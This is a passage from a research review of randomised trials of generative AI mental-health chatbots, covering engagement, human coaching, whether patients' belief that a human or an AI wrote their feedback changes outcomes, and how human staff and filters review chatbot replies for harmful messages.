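| Fall in anxiety score (0 to 21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression score (0 to 27) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

The app held people's attention much better than the workbook, which held it poorly. The average person opened the app fewer than ten times, whereas four uses a week would have meant 24 in all. Time in the app fell by three quarters between the first week and the last. Yet 83% of the app group completed the final survey, for which they were paid, so most had stayed in the study but mostly lost interest in the treatment.

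The chatbot group spent nearly four times as many minutes on treatment as the workbook group, but the differences in anxiety and depression were not statistically significant, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that the two groups improved equally. Minutes may also overstate how much people used the chatbot relative to the workbook, since typing out an exercise in conversation takes longer than reading it on a page. The researchers had planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but they could not track this in the workbook and used time instead. About 10% of the workbook group printed it out, and the researchers could not count what they did on paper.

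The trial had no untreated group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from either treatment. In both groups, people who used their materials for longer improved faster. McFadyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the CBT content helped, but it may equally mean that motivated people both log in more and recover sooner. The researchers also suggest that something extra, such as human supervision, may be needed for use to lead to better results. The trial ran in June and July 2024. Today's far stronger models might keep people using a treatment for longer, but that longer use would still have to lead to recovery.

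Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots and compared the trials that included human assistance with those that didn't. The chatbots reduced symptoms modestly on average (0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). The effect was 0.39 smaller in trials with human assistance, but this difference was not statistically significant (standard error 0.29, *p* = 0.24). The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference. Its published figures imply one of about −1.2 to 0.4, so human help could make the chatbots much less effective or moderately more effective.

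The difference shrank to −0.03, with an implied interval of roughly −0.65 to 0.6, once the analysis also adjusted for the comparison group and for whether the chatbot mainly offered company or helped with a task.

Even a precise estimate would have meant little because of how Zhang and colleagues coded assistance. They counted a study as assisted if a person introduced the chatbot in a preparatory session or gave guidance during its use, so a single demonstration counted the same as regular coaching. They coded one study as assisted because it included a picture of someone helping an older participant with ChatGPT. They coded Therabot as self-guided, although clinicians supervised all of its replies.

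According to the paper's table, only three of the pooled trials had human assistance, and two of those took place in English-speaking lessons for students in China. The effect of a teacher's presence in a language lesson is poor evidence of how much a coach would help someone with depression. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the reviewed studies with some human support, 18 of 26 in its text and seven in its table.

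No published trial appears to have given people the same generative chatbot and randomly assigned some of them a human coach. The closest programmes give every user both. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an anxiety programme from Ieso Digital Health in which an AI-driven agent delivered text written by clinicians, with clinician oversight and support for users. The programme did about as well as human-delivered care, but the comparison groups came from outside the study, and no group used the programme without the human support.

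Reviews of neighbouring fields have the same gap. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* covered 35 studies of digital health programmes and found that human coaches were consistently crucial to keeping people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* discusses that review but concludes that researchers still need experiments to find out when and how to combine AI with human coaching.

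Comparing existing chatbot trials cannot fill the gap either, because they measure engagement differently. In *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) pooled the effects on symptoms in 29 trials. They could not pool engagement because some trials reported how many people kept to the programme, while others reported how often people used it or how many messages they exchanged. In November 2026, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) still described the evidence on sustained engagement as limited in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of the chatbot Clare.

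### What else a coach brings

If a trial found that people stay longer with a chatbot when they have a coach, the coach's presence alone might not be the reason. Coaching adds contact time, reminders, skilled advice and the belief that a person is paying attention, and an ordinary comparison of guided with unguided treatment changes all of these together. Several trials of apps and courses without generative AI have tried to separate these effects.

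The benefit of human support probably doesn't come from reminders alone. Conley and colleagues describe a trial by Bur and colleagues of an online self-help programme for depression, which compared personal guidance and a diagnostic interview beforehand with automated reminders and a motivational module. People with personal guidance improved more and completed more of the programme than those with the other kinds of support. But personal guidance also included advice, which reminders don't.

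In *Digital Mental Health Treatment and Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, Chow, You and colleagues, including Mohr (2026), gave 209 women who had had breast cancer five short apps for skills such as challenging unhelpful thoughts. In the first week, 72 of the women used the apps on fewer than six days, and the researchers randomly assigned these women to have a coach or not. The coach phoned for 30 to 45 minutes, offered a shorter call halfway through, and typically texted every week. The coaches had instructions not to provide counselling.

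The coached women used the apps on more days over the remaining weeks (27.5, compared with 24.0 for the uncoached women). In week 8, the typical coached woman used them on three days and the typical uncoached woman on half a day. At the end of treatment, the coached women also scored 4.1 points lower on a 24-point depression scale, but did not score lower on anxiety.

By six months the difference in depression had disappeared, because the uncoached women had caught up while the coached women's scores had hardly changed since the end of treatment. In this trial, a coach seems to have sped up recovery more than it changed the final outcome. However, only 34 women had a coach, and the researchers ran the depression comparison post hoc. The advantage of about four points is also far larger than the pooled estimate of 0.11 would suggest, so a repeat trial would probably find a smaller advantage.

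Conley and colleagues found that continuing contact did not matter more than a single meeting for how much students used a meditation app. They gave 123 students with symptoms of depression free access to Headspace. Some got only the app, some also attended a 90-minute group orientation, and some attended the orientation and then joined a small group of fellow students who were meant to hold each other to account. Students who attended the orientation meditated for more minutes and completed more sessions than those who got only the app, whether or not they had a peer group. If human support worked mainly by having someone keep watch, continuing contact should have mattered more.

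At the orientation, researchers helped students activate their accounts, explained the app and asked them to set goals. This covered the model's second step, agreeing on expectations, but not much of the third. A peer may also lack the standing of a coach, because in the model people answer to someone they regard as an expert. Every participant had authorised the researchers to see how much they used the app, so even the students given only the app knew that someone could check their use.

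Good design can help keep people using a digital treatment, as a coach does. Saar, Brandes and Baumel (2025), in *Does human support add value to persuasive design-based digital mental health interventions?*, studied an online course for parents of young children with behaviour problems. The software texted parents just before they collected their children, asked short daily questions and gave automatic feedback on the answers. In an earlier trial, 68.9% of parents finished all the modules of the version with these features, compared with 27.9% for a basic version.

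Saar and colleagues then matched 38 parents who had used the improved version alone with 38 who had also received support from a psychologist by chat and phone. The psychologist followed a manual based partly on Mohr's model. Parents with support logged in more often, largely to exchange messages with the psychologist, but they were no more likely to finish (76.3% completed every module, against 81.6% without support). Neither their parenting nor their children's behaviour improved significantly more.

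Because the study used matching, its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, and its sample of 76 could easily miss a modest benefit. The analysis also included only parents who filled in the final questionnaire, so both groups excluded parents who had dropped out, including any who might have stayed with a person's encouragement.

None of these trials varied only the belief that a person is involved. The trial by Hlynsson and colleagues comes closer, since it compares feedback with self-help and also varies what participants believe about who wrote the feedback. Researchers could test the effect of accountability to a person without deceiving participants. Everyone would get the same chatbot and automatic reminders. The researchers would truthfully tell a random half that a named coach reads a weekly summary of their use. The coach would write to participants only in an emergency.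 Contact time and advice would then be nearly equal, so most of any difference in use would come from knowing that a person was looking.

Mohr's model gives some reason to doubt that a coach who reads but never replies would help for long. In that model, patients accept a coach because they get something in return. Without that, the weekly reading could start to feel like surveillance, and people who chose a chatbot to avoid being judged might feel that way from the first day. Adding a third group whose coach also wrote back would show whether getting a reply matters more than having someone read along.

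## Trials that separate the real source of therapy from the believed one

People who think that someone will read their answers may do more of the exercises, as the accountability model predicts. They may also improve because they expect human help to work. Placebo researchers study this effect of expectation. Many patients get better after taking an inert pill, partly because illnesses often ease with time and partly, it seems, because they expect the pill to help. Researchers can learn how much of a real drug's benefit comes from expectation by giving everyone the same drug and varying only what they tell patients about it.

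In one such experiment, which Hlynsson and colleagues cite as a reason to take expectation seriously, patients with social anxiety took the antidepressant escitalopram. Some knew this, but the researchers told the others they were getting an "active placebo", a substance that produces side effects without treating the condition. The response rate among those who were misled was less than a third of the rate among those who knew.

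In psychotherapy, expectation has more ways to affect the outcome because patients do much of the work themselves. Someone who expects an exercise to help is more likely to do it, such as by going to a party they dread, and may be quicker to count a tolerable evening as progress. Because most trials rely on patients' ratings of their own symptoms, expectation could also change the ratings without changing the symptoms. A hopeful patient may report less fear than a discouraged one who feels the same.

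Studies have also found that patients who consider a treatment credible respond better and are more likely to finish it, but this is a correlation. Patients with milder problems, or with good past experiences of therapy, may both expect more from treatment and recover more easily.

If patients who know they are getting an AI improve less than patients who know they are getting a therapist, the AI's messages may have been worse, or the patients may have expected less from them. The Swedish trial separated these explanations by varying the real source and the label independently, as some of the rating experiments did, but over nine weeks of treatment.

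### How the Swedish trial worked

Between August 2025 and April 2026, 366 people completed the first screening questionnaires, and 263 of them qualified. Their average age was 41, and 77% were women. They scored an average of about 40 out of 68 on the social anxiety questionnaire. The researchers excluded people who were at significant risk of suicide, severely depressed or already in psychological treatment.

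Five of the six groups worked through the same online course, one module a week. They learned to test fearful predictions, face feared situations in steps and focus less on themselves around other people. Four of these groups also got written feedback on their homework about once a week. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN clinical trial register, *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), lists the messages as about 200 to 350 words long.

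Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback. Ten were psychology students in their final semester of clinical training and three were licensed psychologists. They knew the researchers might present their words as an AI's, but they didn't know which patients would see them presented that way. OpenAI models drafted the AI feedback, with instructions to match a human therapist's style and clinical content.

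| Who wrote the feedback | What the researchers told participants | People | Belief at the end (0 = certain it was an AI, 100 = certain it was a human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
| Nobody (self-help) | No feedback | 44 | not asked |
| Nobody (waiting list) | Treatment after nine weeks | 43 | not asked |

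Before the researchers assigned anyone to a group, 349 people rated the course on the credibility and expectancy questionnaire, imagining that either a human or an AI wrote the feedback. The average score was 35.0 for the human version and 30.0 for the AI version, a standardised difference of 0.72. The human version was rated higher by 74% of people and the AI version by 14%, while 12% rated the two equally.

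Participants did not always prefer feedback from a human, even when they found a human more credible. Of the 263 participants, 49% preferred a human, 37% had no particular preference and 13% preferred an AI.

### AI feedback against human feedback

The course clearly worked better than the waiting list, but the differences among the treatment groups were small. A positive number in the table means that the group named first ended up more anxious on the social anxiety scale.

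| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment against waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 1.15 | −3.62 to 5.91 |
| Told AI against told human | −0.73 | −5.52 to 4.06 |
| Any feedback against self-help | 0.96 | −4.69 to 6.60 |

The difference of 1.15 points between AI and human feedback was not statistically significant, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Hlynsson and colleagues therefore tested for non-inferiority, which requires researchers to set the largest shortfall they would accept. They chose 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points, since one standard deviation was 11.07 points. Showing non-inferiority required the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie below 3.32. The interval extended to 5.91, so the trial did not show that AI feedback was non-inferior.

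The trial did not show that AI feedback is as good as human feedback, or that it is worse. A disadvantage of 5.91 points would be 43% of the whole treatment's effect, which patients would notice. A second, Bayesian analysis gave a 79% probability that the difference was within the margin, a 17% probability that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that it was better by more than the margin.

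The estimate also depends on how the analysis treats people who dropped out. The main analysis used every weekly score from everyone. An analysis of only the 96 people who completed the final questionnaire, adjusted for their starting scores, put the AI's disadvantage at 3.12 points, almost the whole margin. Hlynsson and colleagues reasonably prefer the main analysis because people who finish a course differ from those who leave. But the main analysis also assumes that the recorded scores of people who left are a good guide to how they would have done.

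The AI feedback caused no obvious extra harm. Participants reported an average of 4.4 negative effects with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most common negative effect was increased anxiety, which people often feel when treatment involves facing what they fear. Depression and general anxiety improved about equally with both.

### The effect of being told "AI"

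People told that an AI wrote their feedback finished 0.73 points less anxious than those told that a human did, but the difference was only about 5% of the treatment effect and far from significant (*p* = 0.88). The label made no detectable difference to the therapeutic alliance either. On a scale from 0 to 30, the groups with the AI label rated the alliance 0.65 points lower, with an interval from −2.86 to 1.57. Neither the real source nor a mismatch between the source and the label detectably changed the alliance.

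The labels, however, only partly changed participants' beliefs. At the end, people who had been told "human" rated their feedback 46.5 on the 100-point belief scale, where higher scores meant more human, and those told "AI" rated it 26.5. Only people who got human feedback with a truthful label leaned towards believing a human wrote it. Those who got AI feedback labelled as human averaged 34.8, so on the whole they suspected an AI. People could partly tell the difference from the writing itself, rating human feedback about 15 points more human than AI feedback regardless of the label.

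Participants had good reason to doubt what they were told about the source. Iterapi's *Forskningspersonsinformation för forskningsstudien*, the Swedish information sheet that applicants read on the trial's online platform, described all six groups and warned that 33% of participants would get misleading information about the source. These participants were all in the four groups with feedback and made up half of those groups. A participant who worked this out would have realised that the label was as likely to be false as true. Patients in a clinic would have less reason to be suspicious.

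An illustrative calculation, which is not in the paper, indicates how much this weakens the test. Assume that symptoms change in proportion to belief. The label moved belief by 20 points out of 100, so a change from complete certainty of a human to complete certainty of an AI would have five times the effect:

- The estimate becomes 5 × −0.73 = −3.65 points.
- The interval becomes 5 × −5.52 to 5 × 4.06, or −27.6 to 20.3 points.

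The whole treatment effect was 13.64 points, so this interval includes the possibility that being certain an AI is writing cancels all of the benefit. The other end of the interval is impossible because it would push the average patient's score below zero. The interval is so wide that the trial provides almost no information about the effect of complete certainty. Even a smaller shift in belief, of 50 points, would give an interval of −13.8 to 10.2.

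The uncertainty is even greater because the 20-point shift is an estimate from 92 people. They also gave their ratings only once, after treatment, when those who had done well may have been more willing to credit a human. The effect of belief may not be proportional to its strength, either. If a patient needs only a slight hope that someone is there, the difference between 26 and 46 could matter more than the difference between 80 and 100.

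The narrower interval, −5.52 to 4.06, is still useful in practice because it estimates the effect of telling patients that an AI writes their feedback, whether or not they believe it. At worst, by this estimate, telling them reduces the benefit by about 4 points, or 30% of the treatment effect. But the estimate applies to people who had agreed to a study in which they might hear the opposite of the truth.

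Hlynsson and colleagues suggest other reasons why low credibility at the start did not lead to worse results. People who imagine an AI during screening may draw on general assumptions that fade once treatment begins. Weekly written feedback may also draw more attention to its content than to its author. The trial did not test either idea.

### What participants knew about the review

In this trial, the AI label referred to AI feedback that people reviewed. The information sheet's section for people assigned to AI feedback said that the research team reviewed every AI message for quality and safety before sending it. The project's public page, Stockholm University's *The CHAI Study*, also said that a psychologist carefully reviewed all AI feedback. Applicants who read either one knew about the review.

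The trial therefore compared believing that a therapist writes the feedback with believing that an AI writes it and a professional checks it. No group had reason to believe that nobody was involved. Even the self-help group could contact the research team if they got markedly worse, and according to the sheet, everyone would be checked on regularly. If patients need to know that a responsible person is somewhere in the process, the trial could not detect the value of that knowledge, because every group had it.

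The psychologist's checking of the messages limits what the result means for chatbots that people use on their own. A psychologist who changes no messages may still reassure patients, and comparing the four feedback groups cannot show whether this happened. Testing it with two more groups, who received the same messages but were truthfully told that nobody had checked them, would have raised an obvious ethical problem.

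The sheet also said that everyone would learn the truth after six months. According to the published account, the researchers offered to tell participants after the final questionnaire, and only about 20% wanted to know. Most may not have cared much who had written to them, although many had stopped answering by then.

### Reasons for caution about the null results

The researchers planned to recruit 480 people but stopped at 263. They estimate that the smaller sample gave the non-inferiority test a 50 to 60% chance of success if AI feedback really was as good, instead of the planned 85% or more. Even full recruitment might not have been enough. With 160 people receiving each kind of feedback instead of 88, and the same dropout rate, the interval would have extended about 3.5 points on each side of the estimate. This exceeds the 3.32-point margin, so the test would have failed even if the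 results had shown no difference between the groups.

Dropout was high and differed between groups. Final scores were available for 96 of the 176 people who got feedback and 20 of the 44 in self-help. The published totals imply that they were also available for 37 of the 43 people on the waiting list, who could still expect treatment.

The researchers registered the trial on 9 April 2026, about seven months after recruitment began. Registering a trial before it starts lets outsiders check that the researchers did not choose the main outcome, margin or analysis after seeing data. Readers of this trial mostly have to trust the researchers on this, though the unflattering non-inferiority result makes it less likely that they chose the margin to suit the data. Per Carlbring, the senior researcher, has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback.

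The most serious problem is that feedback of any kind did not detectably help. People who got feedback finished 0.96 points more anxious than those who worked alone. When planning the trial, the researchers expected feedback to beat self-help by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 5.1 points. The confidence interval for the benefit extends only to 4.69 points, just short of what they expected.

If feedback contributes little, neither its author nor the patient's belief about its author can matter much. Most of the benefit could have come from the course material, which was the same for everyone. The source could matter far more in a treatment that depends on conversation. The comparison with self-help also relies on the 20 people who stayed. They were probably the ones who could manage without help, so the comparison may underestimate how much feedback helps the rest.

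Recruitment may have similarly affected the results about belief. The advertisements mentioned AI, and 83% of participants already used it, so people who would refuse AI feedback probably did not apply. The null result for the label is therefore better evidence about people willing to try AI-supported treatment than about patients in general.

### Human counsellors who posed as an AI

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the real source of therapy and kept participants' belief about the source the same. The researchers assigned 90 young adults in China with mild to severe anxiety to text-based CBT from a chatbot, text-based CBT from student counsellors, or no treatment. They told both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI. Treatment consisted of two one-hour sessions a week for four weeks.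 The ten counsellors were undergraduates who had trained for three months, partly in how an AI writes, and worked under a supervisor.

| | AI chatbot | Student counsellors | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the start (0 to 21) | 7.97 | 9.17 | 8.77 |
| Average fall after four weeks | 1.93 | 3.57 | 0.80 |
| Perceived benefit (15 to 75) | 53.97 | 63.67 | not asked |

Participants thought they had benefited more from the human counsellors, by nearly one standard deviation, even though they believed the counsellors were software. Both groups had been told the same thing, so expectation can't explain the difference, and something in the messages or the exchange must have been better. In interviews afterwards, people described the chatbot as formulaic and poor at picking up emotions, and said the human sessions led to deeper reflection.

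The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Anxiety fell further with the counsellors, but their clients had started more anxious and so had more room to improve. Average anxiety scores at the end were about 6.0 for the chatbot and 5.6 for the counsellors. In the main analysis, neither treatment was significantly better than no treatment, but among the 87 people who completed the study, the counsellors' clients did significantly better than the untreated group.

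The deception probably made the counsellors less effective, since they had to sound like an AI, and some of their clients complained of a mechanical style and slow replies. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is weak by current standards, and the better models of 2026 could well narrow or reverse the gap. The researchers selected these 90 participants from a larger project after collecting its data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

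A trial cannot show the effect of a belief that all its participants share. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, no group believed that a person was writing, not even the clients of the human counsellors. If the researchers had told those clients that a person was writing, the clients might have benefited more or, if they feared judgment, disclosed less.

### An AI app against group therapy

The largest comparison of an AI with human therapists took place in Israel. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with Kai, a conversational app, to face-to-face group therapy, or to a waiting list. At the end, students who used Kai scored 2.17 points lower for anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than those in group therapy, and 2.15 points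 lower than those on the waiting list.

Those two numbers are almost the same, so group therapy did no better than waiting. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the average scores and covers 977 students in what appears to be the same trial.

| Average anxiety | Before | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
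| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

Anxiety rose by about 1.2 points among students in group therapy and those on the waiting list, and fell by 0.9 points among those who used Kai. More than half of Kai's advantage over group therapy therefore came from anxiety rising in the therapy group. The difference looks larger when measured by how many students dropped below the usual threshold for clinical anxiety. Among those who started above it, 56.5% fell below it with Kai, 10.4% with group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list.

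Group therapy did reduce depression more than waiting. Kai reduced it by a further 0.65 points, but that difference was not significant under the researchers' stricter test. Well-being improved most with Kai, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

The human help also took an unusual form. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes groups of 20 participants, with a psychologist leading twelve weekly 90-minute sessions. A student in a group that size gets little individual attention and has 19 other students listening, while Kai was available whenever distress arose. Attendance was high, at 10.3 sessions on average. The registration also describes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling, which is a fairer test of whether it can match a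 therapist.

Students knew which treatment they were getting. According to the registration, only the outcome assessor was blinded, which offers little protection when students rate their own anxiety. Kai differed from group therapy in its source, format, availability and the presence of other people, and students' beliefs about the two also differed. Low expectations of AI evidently did not stop Kai from doing well, but the trial can't separate the effect of belief from those other differences. Kai also had a human support team on call at all hours, according to a university release on EurekAlert!

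Kai's advantage over the waiting list on anxiety was 2.92 points among the loneliest students and 1.14 among the least lonely. The loneliest students also wrote about twice as much. People who avoid closeness gained slightly more than others, which fits the idea that an undemanding listener suits them. However, loneliness was not randomly assigned, and the researchers looked into the role of engagement only after the trial.

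### AI therapy without a human comparison

Two other trials show how people respond when they know they are talking to an AI. *Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to an AI that followed CBT, an AI that followed psychodynamic therapy (which explores hidden feelings and recurring patterns in relationships), or a waiting list. The AI groups used a smartphone app for four weeks and did not know which kind of therapy they were receiving.

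Both AI groups improved, by 8.76 points with CBT and 9.64 with psychodynamic therapy, on the same 68-point scale that the larger Swedish trial used. But the waiting-list group improved by 6.63 points, and neither therapy group was significantly ahead of it at the end of treatment. A month later, the psychodynamic group was significantly ahead of the waiting-list group, by 7.87 points, while the CBT group's 6.22-point lead was not significant.

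Participants still reported a strong alliance with software. Their averages on the same alliance scale, from 0 to 30, were about 22 in the first week and 24 to 25 in the fourth. The averages for later weeks include only people who were still answering, and those who disliked the AI were probably more likely to stop. The researchers paraphrased one participant as saying that it was easier to be oneself with the AI than with a human, whose expectations one tries to meet. Others complained that the AI forgot earlier conversations.

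The Therabot trial compared the Dartmouth chatbot with a waiting list in 210 patients, according to a review, *The Digital Mirror*. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than waiting did. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell by 51% in users with major depression, 31% in those with generalised anxiety and 19% in those with eating disorders.

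These percentages compare users before and after treatment, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway, which can vary a lot. The waiting-list group in *Anna vs. Judith* improved by 16% in four weeks, while the one in the six-group Swedish trial hardly changed in nine weeks.

Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot, roughly as long as eight therapy sessions, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). They reported an alliance with it similar to what patients report with in-person therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, considers the results comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. No patient in the trial saw a therapist, so the comparisons of alliance and results rely on studies of other patients. Questionnaire items about mutual trust or shared goals may also mean something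 different to a person rating a program.

Even so, the alliance ratings are evidence against the claim that patients cannot feel supported by something they know to be a machine. The ratings cannot show whether the same patients would have felt more supported, or recovered more, if they had believed a person was writing.

| Trial | What participants received | What they believed | What prevents a test of belief |
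|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An AI or student counsellors | That it was an AI | Belief was the same in both groups |
| Shoshani and colleagues | An AI app or group therapy | The truth | Belief changed together with the source and format |
| *Anna vs. Judith* | One of two AI therapies | That it was an AI | Belief was the same in both groups |
| Therabot | An AI or a place on a waiting list | The truth | No group had, or believed it had, a therapist |

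### Alliance as a predictor of change

A label could still affect recovery indirectly, by weakening the alliance. Hlynsson and colleagues note that in ordinary therapy, patients whose alliance improves in one session tend to have fewer symptoms by the next, and that feeling better also strengthens the alliance. This makes it hard to tell whether a good alliance helps people recover or whether people like a therapist who is already helping them.

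The six-group Swedish trial measured alliance and anxiety every week, so the researchers could look at which came first. They divided the treatment into three phases and used the 86 people with complete data. A stronger alliance in one phase predicted lower anxiety in the next (*p* = 0.037), but lower anxiety did not predict a stronger alliance later, as one would expect if the alliance contributes to recovery. The researchers acknowledge that the result would not be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The analysis also compares different people with one another, and some may simply be both easier to get on with and quicker to recover.

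The effect was also small. Each extra point of alliance on the 30-point scale went with 0.11 points less anxiety in the next phase. If the AI label lowered alliance by 2.86 points, the largest drop within the trial's interval, anxiety would be about 0.3 points higher in the next phase and less than a point higher by the end of the course. A patient would hardly notice that difference next to a treatment effect of 13.64 points.

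The other trials add suggestive evidence at best. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a stronger alliance in the last week was associated with lower anxiety at the end, but not significantly (*p* = 0.09). In the trial of Kai, ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who rated the app as warmer, more empathic and more professional used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.31), and that those who used it more improved more (−0.58). The abstract instead gives −0.58 as the coefficient for the alliance itself. ReachMD's version fits the arithmetic better, because 0.31 × −0.58 gives the −0.18 that ReachMD reports for the path from alliance through use to symptoms.

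According to the registration, students rated these qualities of Kai only at three months, when treatment was ending. By then they knew whether they felt better, and those who did may have remembered the app as warmer than it seemed at the time. The alliance may also have little effect on recovery in a course with one written message a week. It could matter more in a treatment that consists almost entirely of conversation, such as Therabot's, where nobody has yet randomly varied what patients believe about who is replying.

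## What human oversight does, and what the word can hide

Human oversight means that a person reviews, monitors or corrects an AI system's output and has the power to change it or step in. Providers use the phrase both for a psychologist who reads every draft and for a moderator who sees only the messages a filter picks out. What these people do with the AI's messages determines how many dangerous replies get caught, whatever patients believe about who reads them.

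### Who watches the chatbots that researchers have tested

Of the 21 chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, seven had some human oversight while people were using them.

| Chatbot | Setting | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Eight-week trial | Staff read every reply |
| VCounselor | One-session experiment | Trained counsellors supervised the replies live |
| ExpandXR | Therapist-run sessions | Therapists watched the AI characters and could stop the scene |
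| Limbic Care | Group CBT in the National Health Service | Clinicians monitored conversations for harmful replies |
| Clare | App open to the public | Moderators reviewed what a filter flagged |
| Emohaa | Eight-week trial | Moderators reviewed flagged content |
| ComPeer | One week with stressed students | Researchers stayed in contact with participants |

Including ComPeer is generous, because staying in contact with participants is not the same as reading what the chatbot tells them. Without it the count is six. The closest supervision mostly took place in small studies or in sessions that a therapist was attending anyway. A research team can sit through one session with each participant, but an app that answers at all hours needs another arrangement, and Clare's developers chose a filter backed by people. The review covers studies published by mid-2025 and few commercial products, so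 companies may supervise their chatbots more or less closely than these studies did.

People also shape a chatbot before anyone uses it. More than 100 people spent three years writing the example conversations that taught Therabot how to respond, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. A company that advertises a chatbot "designed by clinicians" may be describing this kind of work, which ends before any patient uses the chatbot.

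A chatbot still needs monitoring after careful preparation. Woebot's developers tested their generative version with up to 42 invented users and found no violations of their rules. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues) reports four instances of undesired behaviour in the trial that followed, including a message that endorsed being hungover. None caused serious harm. The developers knew about them because they had a formal process for recording such events, which only one other study in the review had.

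### How Therabot's staff supervised it

The other study was the Therabot trial, and published accounts disagree about how its supervision worked. The Star reports that a human reviewed every message before the user received it. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review that draws on the trial paper, describes trained staff supervising replies after the chatbot had sent them and contacting participants about inappropriate ones. The second account is more believable because participants were messaging Therabot in the middle of the night, and staff would have had no reason to contact anyone about a reply they had held back.

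*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that staff intervened 28 times, 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot. A call from a person might help a suicidal patient even some time after the message, but a correction might come after the patient had already acted on bad advice.

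The trial assigned 106 people to Therabot, and those who used it sent an average of 260 messages, or roughly 26,000 in all. Staff corrected 13 of the chatbot's replies, or about one in 2,000 if it replied once to each message. The true rate of inappropriate replies could be higher, because the 13 include only those that reviewers noticed and acted on.

Other researchers have described this record differently. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a CBT chatbot for student groups, reports that the Therabot trial noted no adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the 13 corrections as adverse events and do not mention the 15 safety interventions. Both descriptions are possible because none of the 21 studies defined an adverse event for a chatbot. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "no adverse events" how often staff had to step in.

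Reading every message also takes a lot of time. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read a patient's message and the reply. For 26,000 replies, that comes to about 220 hours, or more than two hours per user. Therapists in online courses spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient, or three hours over a nine-week course, and they write the feedback themselves. At that speed, full review of a chatbot that sends this many messages saves little therapist time. Olisaeloka and colleagues call this design unlikely to scale and suggest filters that pick out risky conversations for people to read.

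### What review can catch

An example with invented numbers shows what each approach could achieve. Suppose a chatbot sends one million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful messages they read.

If 1,000 messages are harmful and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful messages they read, then reading a random 5% of all messages would show them about 50 of the harmful ones. They would catch about 40, and the other 960 would get through. If they read every message, they would catch 800 and still miss 200 because they would not recognise those as harmful.

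In the next case, a filter flags 90% of harmful messages and mistakenly flags 2% of harmless ones, which comes to 900 harmful messages and 19,980 harmless ones. Reviewers read all of these and catch 80% of the 900, or 720. The other 280 harmful messages go uncaught, 100 because the filter didn't flag them and 180 because reviewers passed them. The table also includes a weaker filter that flags only 60% of harmful messages.

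| Method | Messages read | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 50,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Flagged by the weaker filter | 20,580 | 480 | 520 |
| Flagged by the better filter | 20,880 | 720 | 280 |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 800 | 200 |

With the better filter, reviewers catch nearly as many harmful messages as they would by reading everything, with about a fiftieth of the work. With the weaker one, even a perfect reviewer would miss 400 harmful messages because the filter never passes them on. The filter therefore limits how many harmful messages reviewers can catch, and patients who read that "clinicians review conversations" have no way of knowing how good it is.

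Random reading catches few harmful messages, but a provider can sample the messages that the filter let through to estimate how many harmful ones it misses. This still takes a lot of reading. With the better filter, a 5% sample of the unflagged messages would be about 49,000 messages, around five of them harmful.

The example makes the filter look more effective by assuming that its mistakes and the reviewer's are unrelated. In practice, a subtle message may get past both. The example also assumes that staff review messages before delivery. Where they review them afterwards, as they apparently did with Therabot, the patient has already read any message they catch.

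### What weakens a reviewer

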